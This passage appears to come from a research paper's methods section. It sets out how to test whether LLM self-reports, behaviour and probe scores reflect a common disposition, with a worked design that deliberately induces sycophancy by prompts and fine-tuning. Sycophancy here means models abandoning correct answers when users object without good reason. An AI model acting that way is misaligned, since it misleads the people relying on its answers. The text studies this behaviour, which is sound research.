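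If some models' self-reports follow their behaviour more closely than others', the regression should let $\beta_W$ vary from model to model. In simulations by Bell and colleagues, leaving out such variation made the standard errors too small. Noise in the behaviour scores biases both slopes towards zero, and it usually affects $\beta_W$ more because averaging removes some of the noise from $\bar{B}_m$. Researchers should therefore repeat each measurement many times before interpreting a difference between the slopes.

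Kocielnik and colleagues fitted a regression of this kind to their 11 models, using self-reports to predict behaviour. Models that described themselves as more neurotic took fewer risks in the card game (standardised between-model slope 0.63, in the expected direction). The within-model slope was close to zero (−0.05), but the neutral settings had produced little repeatable change in neuroticism scores. The between-model slope for agreeableness as a predictor of the rate of giving in was −0.27 (confidence interval −0.92 to 0.38), so the data can't show whether models that describe themselves as more agreeable are more sycophantic.

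In separate sessions, the same analysis found between-model slopes of 0.00 for the questionnaires about specific behaviour in three of the four tasks, probably because of how the researchers scored the behaviour. They scored the same behaviour for its fit with each of two opposite policies. Those two scores average 0.5 however often a model gives in, so there is no difference between models for a self-report to predict.

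### When the same treatment affects models differently

Cronbach had called for research on interactions between individuals and treatments, and in *Beyond the Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (1975) he described it as a flourishing field.

Interactions between training and model provide a further test of whether two measures capture the same disposition. Suppose the same training makes one model give in 40 percentage points more often and another only 5. If self-reports capture the same disposition as this behavior, the first model's self-report should also change more. Correlating the change in behavior with the change in self-report across models tests this. Computing each change by subtracting the model's earlier score also removes any fixed offset. The test would be useless in the worked example because every model changed by the same amount.

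A positive correlation between the changes could also arise because some models respond more strongly to any training, which would increase both changes even if they had separate causes. Inducing an unrelated trait can help test this explanation, because it shows which models are generally easy to change.

### Four possible outcomes

Two measures can agree under both kinds of variance, only one, or neither. In the table, they agree if the relevant slope is clearly positive.

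| Where the measures agree | Best-supported conclusion | Main rival explanation | Observation that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated and naturally occurring variance | Both measures capture a common disposition, which differs between models and can change within one | The inductions affect each measure separately, and so does post-training | Whether a very different induction moves both measures in the same ratio, and whether they still agree among models with similar post-training |
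| Manipulated variance only | Both measures register changes in the disposition, but at least one can't rank existing models | The induction affects each measure by a separate route | Whether training that never describes the trait moves both measures in the same ratio as a prompt does |
| Naturally occurring variance only | One measure helps to rank models like those tested, but doesn't follow changes in the disposition | The induction changed one measure without changing the disposition | Whether an independent check shows that the disposition changed |
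| Neither | The measures don't capture the same disposition | The measures were too noisy, or the disposition hardly varied | Whether they still disagree when both are reliable and an independent check confirms large differences in the disposition |

A slope that isn't statistically significant doesn't establish disagreement unless its confidence interval excludes slopes large enough to matter. With few models, the between-model slope will often be too imprecise to place a result in any row.

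The worked example belongs in the second row, although its between-model slope is strongly negative rather than zero. Noise alone would bring the slope close to zero, so the negative slope suggests that something else, such as training models to admit to faults, affects the two measures in opposite directions.

To place a pair of measures in the table, a researcher has to use the same pair under both kinds of variance. Published results for self-reports, which may also seem to fit the second row, do not come from such a comparison. Self-assessments followed harmful training in the experiments by Vaugrante and colleagues, while self-reports hardly matched behaviour across Contreras's 25 models. These studies examined different traits with different questions, so either difference could explain the contrast.

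### A combined design for sycophancy

The following design tests the narrow claim that a single disposition to give in to users causes a model's behaviour under pushback, its self-report and its probe score.

The researcher fixes the three measures before altering any model. The behavioural measure is the share of correct answers that a model abandons after a user objects without giving a good reason. The self-report is a questionnaire about giving in, with equal numbers of forward and reversed items. The third measure is a probe, for which the researcher specifies the layer, the examples and the fitting method.

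The researcher then uses two different methods to change how readily several open-weight models give in to objections. One is a system prompt at five strengths, from "keep to a correct answer unless the user gives a good reason" to "accept every objection". The other is fine-tuning on conversations in which an assistant gives in to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of objections. The prompts and conversations contain no instructions about how the model should describe itself, and the conversations never name the trait. The researcher writes several prompts for each strength and trains several copies on different conversations, so that the result doesn't depend on one wording or one dataset.

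Training at several strengths shows whether the measures rise together or only distinguish the extremes. It also shows when a measure is near its ceiling. If a model already gives in 95% of the time, stronger training can hardly raise that rate, but its self-report may still have room to rise.

As a control, the researcher induces verbosity with the same two methods at matching strengths and confirms that replies become longer. The added verbosity should have little effect on the sycophancy measures. If the verbose copies also describe themselves as more sycophantic, almost any training may shift the questionnaire scores. Warmth would be a poor control because training for warmth can increase sycophancy.

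As an independent manipulation check, people who don't know how the models were altered read conversations in which users resist good advice about money or health. They judge whether the model backed down without a good reason. Neither the training data nor the behavioural task includes these topics. If the ratings don't rise with the strength of an induction, the researcher can't use that induction to judge the other measures.

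Each measurement takes place in a new conversation, which prevents carry-over. The prompted models need an instruction in every conversation and the trained copies don't, so the trained copies are the better test of self-report.

The researcher fits the probe to conversations from prompted models and tests it on the trained copies. A probe that has only learned to recognise the instruction will fail, because the trained copies never receive it. Within a single trained copy, the probe should also give higher scores to conversations in which the model gives in than to those in which it holds firm. Traces that training leaves in all of a copy's activations couldn't explain that difference. The researcher then fits a probe to the trained copies and tests it on prompted models.

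The last stage applies the measures to untouched models from many developers, at least 29 of them if the aim is to detect a correlation of 0.5. By this stage, the questionnaire items and the choice of layer are fixed. The probe's weights suit only the model they came from, so each untouched model needs a new probe, fitted with the same prompts and method. Scoring the same reference texts in every model puts the probe scores on a roughly common scale. The scores used in the comparison come from ordinary conversations without the fitting prompts.

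The altered models provide the within-model slope, and the unaltered models provide the between-model slope. In the between-model comparison, each model's average should come only from its unaltered version. Otherwise the manipulation strengths the experimenter happened to choose would influence the ranking.

### Results that would count against a common disposition

Researchers can interpret almost any combination of slopes after seeing the results, so they should write down their predictions beforehand. *Integrating Intra and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* recommends stating a theory formally so that researchers can work out which patterns it predicts within and between individuals.

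A simple version of the theory makes numerical predictions about sycophancy. Suppose the prompts raise the rate of giving in from 20% to 80% and the average self-rating from 2 to 4, or one point for every 30 percentage points. If a common disposition affects both scores linearly, and in the same way in every model, training that raises the rate from 20% to 50% should raise the self-rating from 2 to about 3. Two models that have had neither the prompts nor the training, and that give in 20% and 50% of the time, should also differ by about one point in self-rating.

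Provided that the manipulation check succeeds and the measures are reliable, these results would count against a common disposition:

- Training makes the models give in much more often, but their self-ratings stay near 2.
- Inducing verbosity changes the sycophancy scores about as much as inducing sycophancy does.
- The probe separates prompted conversations well but does no better than chance within the trained copies.
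- The untouched models differ widely in how often they give in, but their self-reports or probe scores are unrelated to those differences or run in the opposite direction.

The researcher should also decide in advance how large a shortfall counts against the theory. For example, they could require that the self-rating rise by less than half the predicted amount and that the confidence interval exclude the full amount. An average of 2.1 after training, with an interval from 1.9 to 2.3, would then count against the theory. An average of 2.4, with an interval from 1.7 to 3.1, would be inconclusive.

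The first three failures concern changes within models, so a fixed offset for each model couldn't explain them. In the first failure, the self-report apparently doesn't depend on whatever the training changed. The probe's failure would support a narrower conclusion, because a better probe might still find the disposition. In that case, self-report and behaviour could still share a cause.

Failure among the untouched models is easier to explain away because, as the worked example shows, offsets can hide or reverse the relation between the two scores across models even when one disposition causes both scores within each model. A researcher who gives this explanation should support it with new evidence, such as a finding that the models whose behaviour changed most under training also changed most in their self-reports.
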